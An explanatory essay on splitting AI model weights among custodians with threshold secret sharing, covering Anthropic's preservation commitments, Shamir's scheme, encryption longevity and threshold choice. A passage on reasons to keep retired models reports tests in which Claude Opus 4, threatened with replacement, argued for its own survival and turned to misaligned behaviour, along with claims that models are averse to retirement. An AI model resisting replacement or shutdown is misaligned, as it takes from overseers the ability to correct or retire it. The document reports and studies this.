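# Splitting AI Model Weights Among Independent Custodians by Threshold Secret Sharing

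## Why one holder of model weights is a risk

A trained AI model is stored as a set of computer files. The largest hold the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Unless the company that trained the model publishes the weights, it usually controls every complete copy, so the model lasts only as long as the company looks after the files. The company could instead use threshold secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that divides a secret among several independent holders so that a fixed number of them must cooperate to recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. For an AI model, the secret can be the weights or the key that decrypts them.

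### What there is to keep

Model weights do nothing by themselves, so it is somewhat misleading to call them a model's brain, as people often do (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). To run them, a computer also needs the architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together into layers and in what order the machine multiplies and adds them. It needs the tokenizer, a table and a set of rules that cut text into short pieces and give each piece a number. The model learned to respond to those particular numbers, so a different table would turn its input into gibberish. The computer also needs inference code, the program that loads everything onto the chips and produces the answers. *Model weight preservation*, by the philosopher Bradford Saad (2026), uses "weight preservation" as shorthand for keeping the weights together with the architecture and the inference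 code, and any serious archive has to do the same. The extra parts are tiny next to the weights, so they are easy to copy but also easy to overlook.

Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, gives an unofficial figure of 1.76 trillion weights for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the model would take up about 3.5 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Current frontier models may well be larger, but even one ten times the size would fit on a few hard drives.

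Storing a model's weights is therefore cheap, and most of the money goes to keeping the model in service. Saad asked three language models what it would cost to store one copy of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, and each estimated less than $100 a year. Chatbots' guesses about a model of undisclosed size are weak evidence, but these are about what one would expect to pay for a few terabytes of archival storage.

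### One company's promise

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It called this a small and low-cost first step. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and store a report with the transcripts alongside the weights.

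Anthropic restated the promise in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. It added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. It also said for the first time that it would "try to find a way" to preserve the weights if the company ceased to exist.

The exception probably makes the promise more believable, since few people would trust a company that vowed to keep every file regardless of court orders. The second change is harder to believe because it states an intention without a mechanism. Anthropic names no successor to hold the weights and no fund to pay for storage, and a company in its last months, facing creditors and losing engineers, would struggle to design an archive. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, and plans to tell Claude, among other facts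 about its situation, that model weights aren't deleted. If the archive fails, Anthropic will have told its own models something false.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company, so the weights could be lost if the company fails. Mowshowitz (2025) pointed out this gap in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He thought it practical for Anthropic to commit to ensuring that others could take over the weights and hold them until they were safe to release. That is close to a request for outside custodians, though he did not explain how they would work.

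The wording of the November commitment had not changed by August 2026. In late November, Anthropic still pointed developers to it in *Model deprecations*, its running list of current and retired models, and said it hoped to make past models public again at some point. The list also gives an idea of how fast the archive grows, with six models leaving service between February and August 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scheduled to follow on 30 November.

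When Anthropic made its promise, Mowshowitz thought it went beyond anything he had seen from other developers. OpenAI promises customers notice. Its *Deprecations* sets minimum periods between announcing a retirement and carrying it out, unless safety or compliance requires something faster. This notice covers access to a model, which reveals very little about whether the model's files exist or who has them. Access can also end in one place and continue in another. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but left developers' access unchanged for the time being. Some business customers kept it inside ChatGPT until 3 April, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*.

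### Reasons to keep a retired model, and doubts about them

Part of Anthropic's case rests on tests in which Claude Opus 4, threatened with replacement in fictional scenarios, argued for its own continued existence. Anthropic reports that the model strongly preferred ethical means but turned to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when a scenario left it none. A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist replacement. Anthropic also mentions researchers who want to compare old models with new ones, and users who prefer a particular model. "Most speculatively", it adds, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Mowshowitz, in a passage that Saad quotes, makes a further argument about cooperation, which is that future models will know how people treated earlier ones and will form their expectations accordingly. He concludes that developers should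 build a record of acting well even while unsure whether the models matter morally.

These reasons place different requirements on an archive. A researcher needs the exact files and a machine to run them on, regardless of the files' moral status. The safety argument works only if the model believes the promise and cares about what was promised. The welfare argument requires a stronger assumption, that keeping weights does some good for whatever might have welfare.

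Saad doubts this last step. He likes the commitment as a precedent and the norm of avoiding irreversible acts, but he questions whether weights on a disk keep anyone alive. If someone preserved your DNA after your death and later used it to create people who led flourishing lives, you would not expect to wake up as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for harm done to you. He concedes an important difference, that weights encode a model's psychology while DNA does not encode a person's. But if a distant galaxy held a perfect double of him, with the same genes and psychology, the double's survival would not be his.

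What has to persist may be the particular hardware that runs the weights. Preserving it would mean never reusing the chips, which the three chatbots estimated would cost a million to 100 million times as much as storing one copy. It may instead be a single conversation, which may pass through several machines, and then it is even less clear what a stored file preserves. Saad finds weight preservation more promising if a mind survives in the copies it causes, though most copies would leave no descendants of their own.

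All of this also applies to split custody. Custodians keep information, and whoever recovers a model from them decades later will run it on machines that have never run it before. The designers can reasonably aim to make that exact model runnable again, but they cannot promise that anyone will have survived the interval. The research case is the strongest of these cases because it doesn't depend on any of this.

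Antra Tessera and Janus, who founded the research group Anima Labs, argue in *On Deprecations* (2025) that retiring a model is wrong even if its weights survive, which they assume throughout. By retirement they mean that the general public can no longer use the model through a commercial service. This ends the model's conversations, its working relationships, and the communities that formed around it. People move on to other tools, so a model restarted years later returns as a newcomer. Tessera and Janus grant that stored weights are valuable because they keep future instances possible, but point out that storing the weights does not itself bring the model back.

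*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) addresses the objection on the group's behalf, though the group's founders did not review the essay. Starlight reports that many Claude models, especially older ones, show strong aversion to their own retirement. Newer models show much less, and she suspects this reflects psychological damage rather than contentment.

Anthropic has partly answered the objection in one case. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. Anthropic did not commit to doing this for every model, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. Tessera and Janus dispute the size of that cost. Even if they are right about retirement, the case for an archive still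 holds, since a model can't return to service if nobody kept it. But their remark about "can" and "will" applies more strongly under split custody, because several custodians would have to agree before anyone could switch the model back on.

### Loss, release and the locked archive

The most basic risk is that the sole holder permanently loses the weights. An engineer might delete the wrong storage volume, a buyer of the holder's bankrupt business might wipe disks it doesn't need, or the holder might lose the key to an encrypted file.

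Release means that someone unauthorised obtains the complete, readable weights. The harm depends on the model. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls openly available models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. A leak of such a model would mostly hurt its owner's business. A leak of a dangerous model could do severe damage, and nobody could undo it by recalling the files that strangers had copied. Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, would rather delete the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model than run that risk.

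A model's weights can also survive undamaged but be unusable, because the people with the keys refuse to unlock them or because the last copy of the tokenizer has been lost.

A single holder is exposed to all of this through one management, one staff and, in large part, one government. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government pulled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest general-use model at the time. Withdrawing a model is much less drastic than deleting it, and by late November Anthropic listed Fable 5 as active, but the government had to deal with only one company.

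Keeping more full copies of the weights protects against loss but gives thieves more places to steal them from. At these prices, Anthropic could give a full set of files to five universities, but a thief could then target the one with the weakest security.

Secret sharing avoids that trade-off, at least in part. Each of the five institutions, now a custodian, receives a share, a piece of data that reveals nothing useful alone. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a threshold, say three, and any three custodians can then combine their shares to recover the secret exactly. In the standard form of the method, two shares contain no information about the secret, so two custodians cannot recover it however much computing power they have. The model can survive a fire at one institution and the bankruptcy of another, and a burglar who robs two of them still cannot reconstruct the model. An authorized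 recovery of the weights is called an opening. If three custodians recover them secretly and against the rules, that is collusion, and it amounts to a release. If three withhold their shares, which is called refusal, the remaining two fall short of the threshold and the model stays locked.

### What a split protects against while the developer keeps a copy

Suppose Anthropic split the weights of Claude Opus 3 among five custodians in this way but also kept its own copy. If the company later collapsed, any three custodians could recover the model, so the split would protect well against loss. It would not prevent theft, because a thief could still take the weights from Anthropic's servers. The risk of release would rise slightly, since three corrupt custodians could also leak the model. The custodians' ability to refuse access would hardly matter while the company could open its own copy.

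The shares protect against release only when no complete copy remains outside the scheme. A thief then has to rob or corrupt three separate institutions. But without a spare copy, losing three shares destroys the model permanently, and three custodians can block access to it by refusing to provide their shares.

Deleting every complete copy of the weights is harder than erasing one folder, because copies sit in backups and on the machines that answer customers, some of which belong to other companies. According to Tessera and Janus, Amazon's Bedrock service hosts Claude models separately and starts them from stored images. Anthropic notes that such partners set their own retirement dates. Outsiders have no easy way to check a developer's claim that no copies remain.

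Splitting a model's weights also cannot prevent their theft while the model is in service. Claude Opus 3 is still available to subscribers, for example, so the machines that serve it must have its weights. If a developer followed Anima Labs' advice and never switched a model off, splitting its weights could protect against their loss but not their theft.

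## Splitting the weights or splitting a decryption key

A developer can divide the weights among the custodians, or encrypt the weights and divide only the decryption key. Dividing the key is much easier because a key is far smaller than the weights, but the model then stays secret only as long as nobody breaks the encryption. Both approaches use the same mathematics, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

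### Shamir's scheme by hand

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial with k coefficients. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, hides the secret in such a polynomial and gives each custodian one point on its curve.

Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it, a 3-of-5 threshold. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and writes

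f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x².

The dealer calculates modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. For custodian 3, the formula gives 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves 41. The five shares are 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives, and the dealer destroys the formula.

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by calculating 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3). The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 cancel both random numbers, since the 17 is multiplied by 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 and the 5 by 3 − 12 + 9 = 0, while the 42 is multiplied by 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. With the shares above, 3·64 − 3·96 + 41 = −55, and adding 97 gives 42. Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers.

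Suppose only custodians 1 and 2 combine their shares, 64 and 96. If the secret is 42, the dealer must have picked the random numbers 17 and 5. If it is 43, the dealer must have picked 64 and 54, and if it is 0, 80 and 81. For each of the 97 possible secrets, exactly one pair of random numbers produces these two shares. Since the dealer was equally likely to pick any pair, the shares give no reason to favour one secret over another.

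The same proof works for any threshold k. Each guess at the secret, combined with k − 1 shares, gives k points, which exactly one formula fits. The dealer was equally likely to choose each of these formulas. The proof holds however powerful the attacker's computer is, and it doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

The scheme protects the secret only if the dealer follows the procedure exactly. If the dealer skipped taking remainders, the two custodians could calculate 2·64 − 96 = 32, which equals the secret minus twice the second random number, and conclude that the secret is even. The dealer must also allow the random numbers to be zero. If the second one, which multiplies x², were never zero, custodians 1 and 2 could rule out 32, the one secret that falls on the straight line through their points. Real software replaces 97 with a much larger prime, or uses a number system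 with 256 elements that handles one byte at a time.

### Three designs for a two-terabyte model

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes (TB), and wants any five of seven custodians to be able to open it together. The next section covers how to choose the five and the seven.

The developer could apply Shamir's scheme to every byte of the weights. I'll call this direct sharing because it has no standard name.

 

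Each custodian receives one byte for every byte of the model, so each share is 2 TB and the seven together take up 14 TB. The shares cannot be smaller, because four custodians who pool their shares learn nothing about the model, and adding a fifth share lets them reconstruct all of it. The fifth share must therefore carry as much information as the model itself.

Direct sharing also uses four fresh random numbers per byte, or 8 TB in total. A hardware source producing one gigabit per second would need about 18 hours to generate them. To save time, a dealer might instead stretch a short random seed with a software generator, but direct sharing would then lose its main advantage, because its secrecy would depend on that generator, which is often built from a cipher.

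Alternatively, the developer can encrypt the weights with a cipher such as AES-256 and give every custodian the full encrypted file (the ciphertext) and a share of the 32-byte key. The seven copies again come to 14 TB, but the key shares add only 224 bytes. The dealer needs 160 random bytes, including the key.

Much of the software for this exists. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each block of weights under its own random key, then encrypts those keys under one master key. A developer would only have to split the master key. Encrypting the weights in blocks also helps because AES-GCM, the mode of AES the paper gives as an example, can process only about 64 gigabytes in one operation. AES-GCM also gives each block a tag that exposes any later change. The file's header stays readable, so custodians would see the name and shape of every block,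 which gives away much of the architecture. Split custody would protect the master key, which Zhu and colleagues leave to a service that they assume is trustworthy and whose own protection they treat as out of scope.

Dispersal takes much less space than storing full copies. Michael Rabin worked out the technique in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989). It uses an erasure code, which cuts a file into fragments so that some of them are enough to rebuild it. The formula from the previous example works as an erasure code if all three of its numbers, 42, 17 and 5, are data. The results 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58 are then fragments of a three-number message. Any three fragments are enough to recover the whole message, and each is a third of its length.

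Removing the random numbers from the formula makes the fragments shorter but also removes the secrecy. Anyone with the fragments 64 and 96 learns that the first number minus twice the third is 32. Hugo Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) solves this by encrypting the file, dispersing the ciphertext, and splitting the key with Shamir's scheme. In the 5-of-7 case, each custodian stores a fifth of the ciphertext, or 0.4 TB, for a total of 2.8 TB.

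| Design | Each custodian stores | Total | What must survive | If the cipher fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing | 2 TB share | 14 TB | Five shares | Nothing changes |
| Full copies, split key | 2 TB ciphertext, 32-byte key share | 14 TB | One ciphertext, five key shares | Any one copy exposes the model |
| Dispersal, split key | 0.4 TB fragment, 32-byte key share | 2.8 TB | Five fragments, five key shares | Five fragments expose the model, fewer expose part of it |

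Full copies protect best against loss. Suppose each custodian has a one-in-ten chance of losing its large file before anyone can replace it, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the seven lose theirs is about 2.6%, and under direct sharing or dispersal that would destroy the model. With full copies, the model would be lost only if all seven lost theirs, a chance of one in ten million. The scheme still needs five key shares, but each is only 32 bytes, so a custodian can engrave it on a metal plate and lock it in a safe. The developer can also leave extra copies of the ciphertext with a library that holds no key share.

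Dispersal saves 11 TB, which is worth little at the storage prices in the previous section unless the archive holds hundreds of models. A better reason to use it is that no single custodian has the complete ciphertext. Direct sharing is the most cumbersome of the three methods. The custodians must look after five very large files, and replacing old shares with new ones (resharing) means moving terabytes, compared with a few bytes for a split key. A developer would choose direct sharing mainly because they doubted the cipher.

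### How long the cipher will last

Custodians can replace their copies of the ciphertext with better-encrypted ones, but a thief who copied the old file in 2027 will still have it in 2060. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". In the design with full copies, a thief needs to rob only one custodian and then wait until the encryption can be broken.

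Ciphers have failed within an archive's lifetime before. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine broke it by trying keys for 56 hours until one worked. This was possible because the keys were only 56 bits long. AES-256 keys are 256 bits long, so there are 2²⁰⁰ times as many to try.

An attacker might still find a shortcut, and in 2026 AI models began to look for them. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sped up an attack on AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and AES-256 has fourteen rounds. The attack also needs an impractical number of chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker picks and the victim encrypts under the same key. An attacker can't get messages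 encrypted this way with an archive's key, because the dealer encrypts the files once and then splits the key.

JP Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, saw no threat to AES in this. He points out in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that Mythos found nothing stronger, which may be the more significant result. AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same key encrypts and decrypts. Designers of such ciphers try to remove every pattern that would let an attacker describe the scrambling more simply, which leaves little mathematical structure to exploit. Aumasson also argues that nearly all known attacks are variations on one technique, which researchers have explored for decades.

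The other attack in the same announcement fits this argument because its target, HAWK, has plenty of the structure that AES mostly lacks. HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme built on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Mythos found a hidden symmetry in it and recovered the key of a deliberately small version in under four hours.

Aumasson's point about well-explored territory is weaker. He made it in July, before OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. An attacker can rewrite the search for an AES key as one of these problems, so the result could matter in principle. But the rewritten problem has thousands of variables, while the key has only 256 bits, and an algorithm that is faster only on enormous problems may not be faster than trying every key.

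The warnings of late 2026 mostly concern public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on keys and sign documents. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no immediate, widespread threat and named no algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outside guesses, including one by the software maintainer Filippo Valsorda that the discovery is an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Steven Bellovin reaches a similar conclusion in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) and infers that the older RSA method has survived. None of this points to AES, but outsiders cannot be certain while the details remain secret.

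A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography outright, but it would threaten AES-256 much less. The best known general attack on AES-256, Grover's algorithm, reduces the search from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. A million machines working together would be only a thousand times faster. AES-128 would need about 2⁶⁴ steps, or roughly 600 years on one such machine, which is a good reason to use the longer key. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan of NIST, the US standards agency, for replacing vulnerable algorithms. The plan covers signatures and key establishment, which AES is not used for.

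An archive can still depend on public-key cryptography if the dealer sends the shares over the internet. An eavesdropper can record the traffic and decrypt it years later, and five recorded shares are as useful as five stolen ones. This applies to direct sharing too. The new post-quantum methods should help, and NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its own on 3 December after assessing an attack that Anthropic had published. The attack needs a quantum computer, and *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Sending the shares by courier on hard drives avoids relying on public-key cryptography for delivery.

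CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which reviewed that attack, recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. The recommendation was meant for public-key schemes, but it works equally well for stored files. A developer can encrypt the weights with AES-256 and then again with an unrelated cipher such as ChaCha20, using a separate key, so that an attacker has to break both. This adds 32 bytes of key and some computing time.

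How long the secret has to last also matters. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, while hardly anyone would care about his shopping history by then. Many model weights are probably closer to the shopping history, because a leak in 2060 would add little danger if public models had overtaken the archived one within a few years. This reasoning fails if the concern is the model's own welfare, since someone could mistreat a stolen copy at any date.

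For most models, keeping full copies encrypted under two ciphers with a split key seems the sensible choice, because losing the model is more likely than a cipher being broken. Splitting the weights directly suits a model whose release would still be disastrous several decades from now. At 14 TB, it takes no more storage than full copies. It also requires 18 hours of random number generation and seven couriers, which a developer with that concern would presumably accept.

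### Why handing out layers is not secret sharing

A simpler idea is to give each custodian a different set of the model's layers. Nobody then has the whole model, and the developer needs no cryptography. But each custodian can read its own layers, and if any custodian's layers are lost, the model is incomplete.

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, studied how much protection such a split gives. They wanted two parties to train and run a model together, with each able to veto its use. One party might hold the first layer, for example, and the other the rest. A dishonest party could try to recreate the part it lacked by training, which Martic and colleagues called the model completion problem.

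They trained a network, replaced one layer with fresh random numbers, and trained it again on the original data. They then divided the number of retraining steps by the number the original training had needed to reach the same performance. A result of 1 means that having the other layers saved the thief no training steps, and a result near 0 means that the thief could make up for the missing layer with a small fraction of the original training.

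Full recovery typically took 39–44% of the original training for AlexNet and 34–36% for ResNet50, both image-recognition networks. Partial recovery could take much less. To regain 90% of the improvement from training, ResNet50 needed only 2–15% of the steps it had originally taken to get that far, depending on which part was missing, and AlexNet needed about half.

The size of the missing part made little difference. ResNet50's first layer has 9,536 weights and one of its later blocks has about six million, yet each took around 35% to restore completely. The retraining schedule may partly explain this. It cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, after 20,000 of 60,000 steps, and full recovery came shortly afterwards in every case. A different schedule might well have been faster. Martic and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits and think much quicker methods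 are likely.

Models trained to play video games were harder to complete, because a damaged player no longer generates good games to learn from. Restoring the first layer of one such model, A3C, took 66% of the original training even with the better of the two main methods. When another model, Rainbow, kept its record of past games, full recovery took between 39% and 52% of the original training, down from about 70%.

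Withholding one layer of a model is poor protection for an archive. If the model cost $100 million to train, a thief who had the data and all the other layers could recover it for $40 million or less, and could get a slightly worse model for much less. Martic and colleagues thought that having to spend 40% of the cost of a very expensive training run might deter a thief, and that may be enough for their purpose.

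Later work suggests that partial models are even more useful. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers of some open language models and, after a little retraining, saw only a small drop on question-answering tests. In *PrivDNN* (2026), Ren, Liu and colleagues tried to hide the most important parts of a small network that reads handwritten digits. They tested all 120,120 ways of encrypting two filters (small groups of weights) in its first layer and six in its second. Under the choice that scored best, authorised users got 99% of digits right, but someone without the key still got 77% without any retraining, compared with 10% for random guessing. The network is far simpler than a frontier model, however.

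These results also matter for dispersal, because a common kind of erasure code gives five custodians unmodified slices of the ciphertext and gives the other two mixtures of those slices. If the cipher failed, a thief with four unmodified slices could read four-fifths of the weights and try to train the rest. With direct sharing, four shares would contain 8 TB of random-looking numbers and no information about the model.

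### Detecting a false share

Shamir's scheme does not reveal whether a share is genuine. If custodian 3 in the small example submits 40 instead of the 41 it received from the dealer, the calculation gives the wrong secret, 41, with no sign of an error. If the secret is an encryption key, the custodians would notice because the weights would not decrypt, but they would not know which share was wrong. The dealer might also have given out inconsistent shares, deliberately or by mistake, so that different groups of custodians recover different secrets.

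If all seven custodians in a 5-of-7 scheme take part and one share is false, they can still recover the key by trying each of the 21 possible groups of five until one works. This is quick for a key but slow for 2 TB shares of the weights, and it doesn't help a custodian who wants to check a share on the day it arrives.

Verifiable secret sharing lets custodians make that check without revealing anything to each other. Paul Feldman published a practical version in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1987). The dealer disguises each number in the formula by raising an agreed base to the power of that number, then publishes the results. In the small example, the base could be 16, with each power replaced by its remainder after division by 389. The dealer would then publish 25 for 16⁴², 370 for 16¹⁷ and 221 for 16⁵.

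Custodian 3 holds the share 41 and calculates 16⁴¹, which is 269. It then combines the published numbers the way the formula combines the originals. The result, 25 · 370³ · 221⁹, is also 269, so the share is genuine. A share of 40 would have given 187. Every custodian checks against the same three published numbers, so if all the checks succeed, any three custodians will recover the same secret.

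With numbers this small, anyone could find the 42 behind the 25 by trying every power. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method on an ordinary computer can find the exponent, and many use elliptic curves. But a large quantum computer, or a good enough attack on the chosen curve, would let someone compute the secret from the published numbers without holding a single share. This is a serious flaw for an archive meant to last decades, because it makes a key that was safe from quantum computers vulnerable to them.

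Torben Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1991) removed the flaw. The dealer mixes a second set of random numbers into the published values and gives each custodian a second number to use in the check. Every possible secret then fits the published values equally well, so no computer can extract the real one from them. Someone who broke the underlying mathematics could make a false share pass the check, but would learn nothing about the model. For an archive, this is much less serious than a leak, because the custodians can replace checks that become weak but nobody can take back a leaked secret.

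Pedersen's method suits a 32-byte key, where the extra numbers take up a few hundred bytes. It is unwieldy for sharing the weights directly. The dealer would have to cut the 2 TB into about 62 billion key-sized pieces and publish five values for each, about 10 TB in total. Each custodian would also need a second number for every piece, which would double the size of every share.

For direct sharing, a check that needs less computation is to publish a hash of each share, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can reveal at most 32 bytes of information about a 2 TB share. Comparing hashes shows whether a custodian has returned what the dealer handed out, but not whether the dealer's shares were consistent. The dealer can test that by rebuilding the files from several different groups of shares before deleting the original.

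Custodians who must rely on a scheme for decades also have good reason to prefer one whose proof is simple enough for them to check. Aumasson asked language models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from Eurocrypt 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them, although a faulty proof does not mean the scheme itself is insecure.

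## Choosing how many custodians and how many must agree

The designer of a split-custody scheme has to choose the number of custodians, n, and the number who must cooperate to recover the model, k. Raising k makes the model harder to steal, because a thief needs k shares. It also makes the model easier to lose, because nobody can recover it once fewer than k shares survive, which happens when n − k + 1 custodians have lost theirs. In a 5-of-7 scheme, a thief would have to corrupt five custodians, but the model is lost if any three lose their shares.

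A corrupted custodian may have joined a plot or may only have let a thief copy the share. A custodian who refuses to provide a share has the same effect as a lost share for as long as the refusal lasts, so a 5-of-7 archive can't be opened if two shares are lost and one custodian refuses.

To survive u lost shares and v corrupted custodians, a scheme needs k = v + 1 and n = u + v + 1. Surviving two of each takes a 3-of-5 scheme, and surviving two losses and four corruptions takes 5-of-7. Shamir's 1979 paper suggested n = 2k − 1, as in 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 4-of-7, which tolerates as many lost shares as stolen ones.

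### How likely each failure is

Suppose every custodian has the same chance p of losing its share in a given year and the same chance q of becoming corrupted, and that one custodian's troubles have no bearing on another's. The chance that exactly i of the n custodians lose their shares is C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i custodians from n. Adding up the cases that are bad enough gives the two formulas:

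P(loss) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

P(release) = Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

Raising k by one adds a term to the first sum and removes one from the second, so loss becomes more likely and release less likely. Adding a custodian without changing k has the opposite effect on both probabilities.

The table below uses illustrative guesses of 2% for p and 1% for q. In the 2-of-3 case, the chance that exactly two custodians lose their shares is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, or 0.001176. The chance that all three do is 0.02³, or 0.000008. The chance that at least two do is the sum, about 0.12%.

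| Rule | Yearly chance of loss | Yearly chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 1% |
| 3-of-3 | 5.9% | 1 in a million |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.001% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.0005% | 1 in 3 million |
| 5-of-7 | 0.026% | 2 in a billion |

With 3-of-3, the model is about three times as likely to be lost as with a single holder, because losing any one of the three shares loses the model. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 and then to 4-of-7 improves both columns, so adding custodians helps a good deal if k rises along with n.

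The smallest figures are the least reliable because they are the most sensitive to the assumed value of q. Under 5-of-7, the chance of release is roughly proportional to q⁵, so if each custodian's chance of corruption were 5% instead of 1%, release would be about 2,900 times as likely, or six in a million.

### The 2025 IACR election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used a 3-of-3 rule for its 2025 election and could not read the result. In August, its board named Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Moti Yung and Dario Fiore as the election committee (IACR, 2025). Under the association's bylaws, they also served as trustees, the election's equivalent of custodians. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November to fill three director and four officer posts.

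The association used Helios, an open-source voting system that runs in a web browser. Each trustee generates a private key and a matching public key, and Helios combines the public keys into one that encrypts every vote. The software can add up the votes without decrypting them, so the trustees only have to decrypt the totals. The decryption key is the sum of the three private keys. Nobody ever calculates that sum, but all three private keys are needed to decrypt anything.

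Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but Yung could not because he had lost his private key, which IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". On 21 November IACR annulled the vote and opened a new one, with the same candidates and electoral roll, to run until 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee and was replaced by Michel Abdalla, then IACR's president. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that IACR also changed the rule to 2-of-3 and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. The second vote evidently produced a result, since IACR lists four officers and three directors with terms starting in 2026.

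These trustees were professional cryptographers who had to keep a small file safe for little more than a month. One lost key is far too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, but it suggests that assuming 2% a year is not absurdly pessimistic.

*REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2024) had already pointed out that this way of combining keys is even more fragile than using a single key, because losing any one of them stops the count. The paper also described remedies. At a Belgian university election that used Helios, trustees kept spare copies of their private keys on USB sticks. Such a backup doesn't change k or n. It makes each trustee less likely to lose the key but gives a thief another copy to find.

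The association had wanted to prevent any two trustees from secretly working out the result or reading individual votes. heise online's *WTF* infers that the association considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. On the table's assumptions, loss under 3-of-3 is about 60,000 times as likely as release, so collusion would have to be enormously worse than loss to justify the rule.

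Under the new rule, any two of the three trustees can collude to read the votes, which the original rule prevented. A reader made this point in the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), and another commenter proposed 3-of-5. That would have been a better fix, because two trustees still could not have read the votes, and the chance of losing the key is about 15 times lower than under 2-of-3, according to the table. It would have required finding two more trustees.

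Helios has no built-in way to let some of the trustees decrypt without the rest, though third-party modified versions do, according to the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025). Three trustees can get the same effect without new software. Benaloh and colleagues suggest that they sit around a table and each give a copy of their private key to the person on their left. Each trustee then holds two of the three keys, so any two trustees hold all three. This would work just as well for the key to an archived model.

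The association could ask its members to vote again, but a developer that loses an archived model would be very unlikely to get the same weights by retraining on the same data.

### Weighing loss against release

The best rule depends on how bad each failure would be, which the table does not show. Moving from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 raises the yearly chance of loss by about 258 in a million and lowers the chance of release by about 0.34 in a million. The higher threshold is therefore worth choosing only if a release would do more than about 760 times as much harm as a loss.

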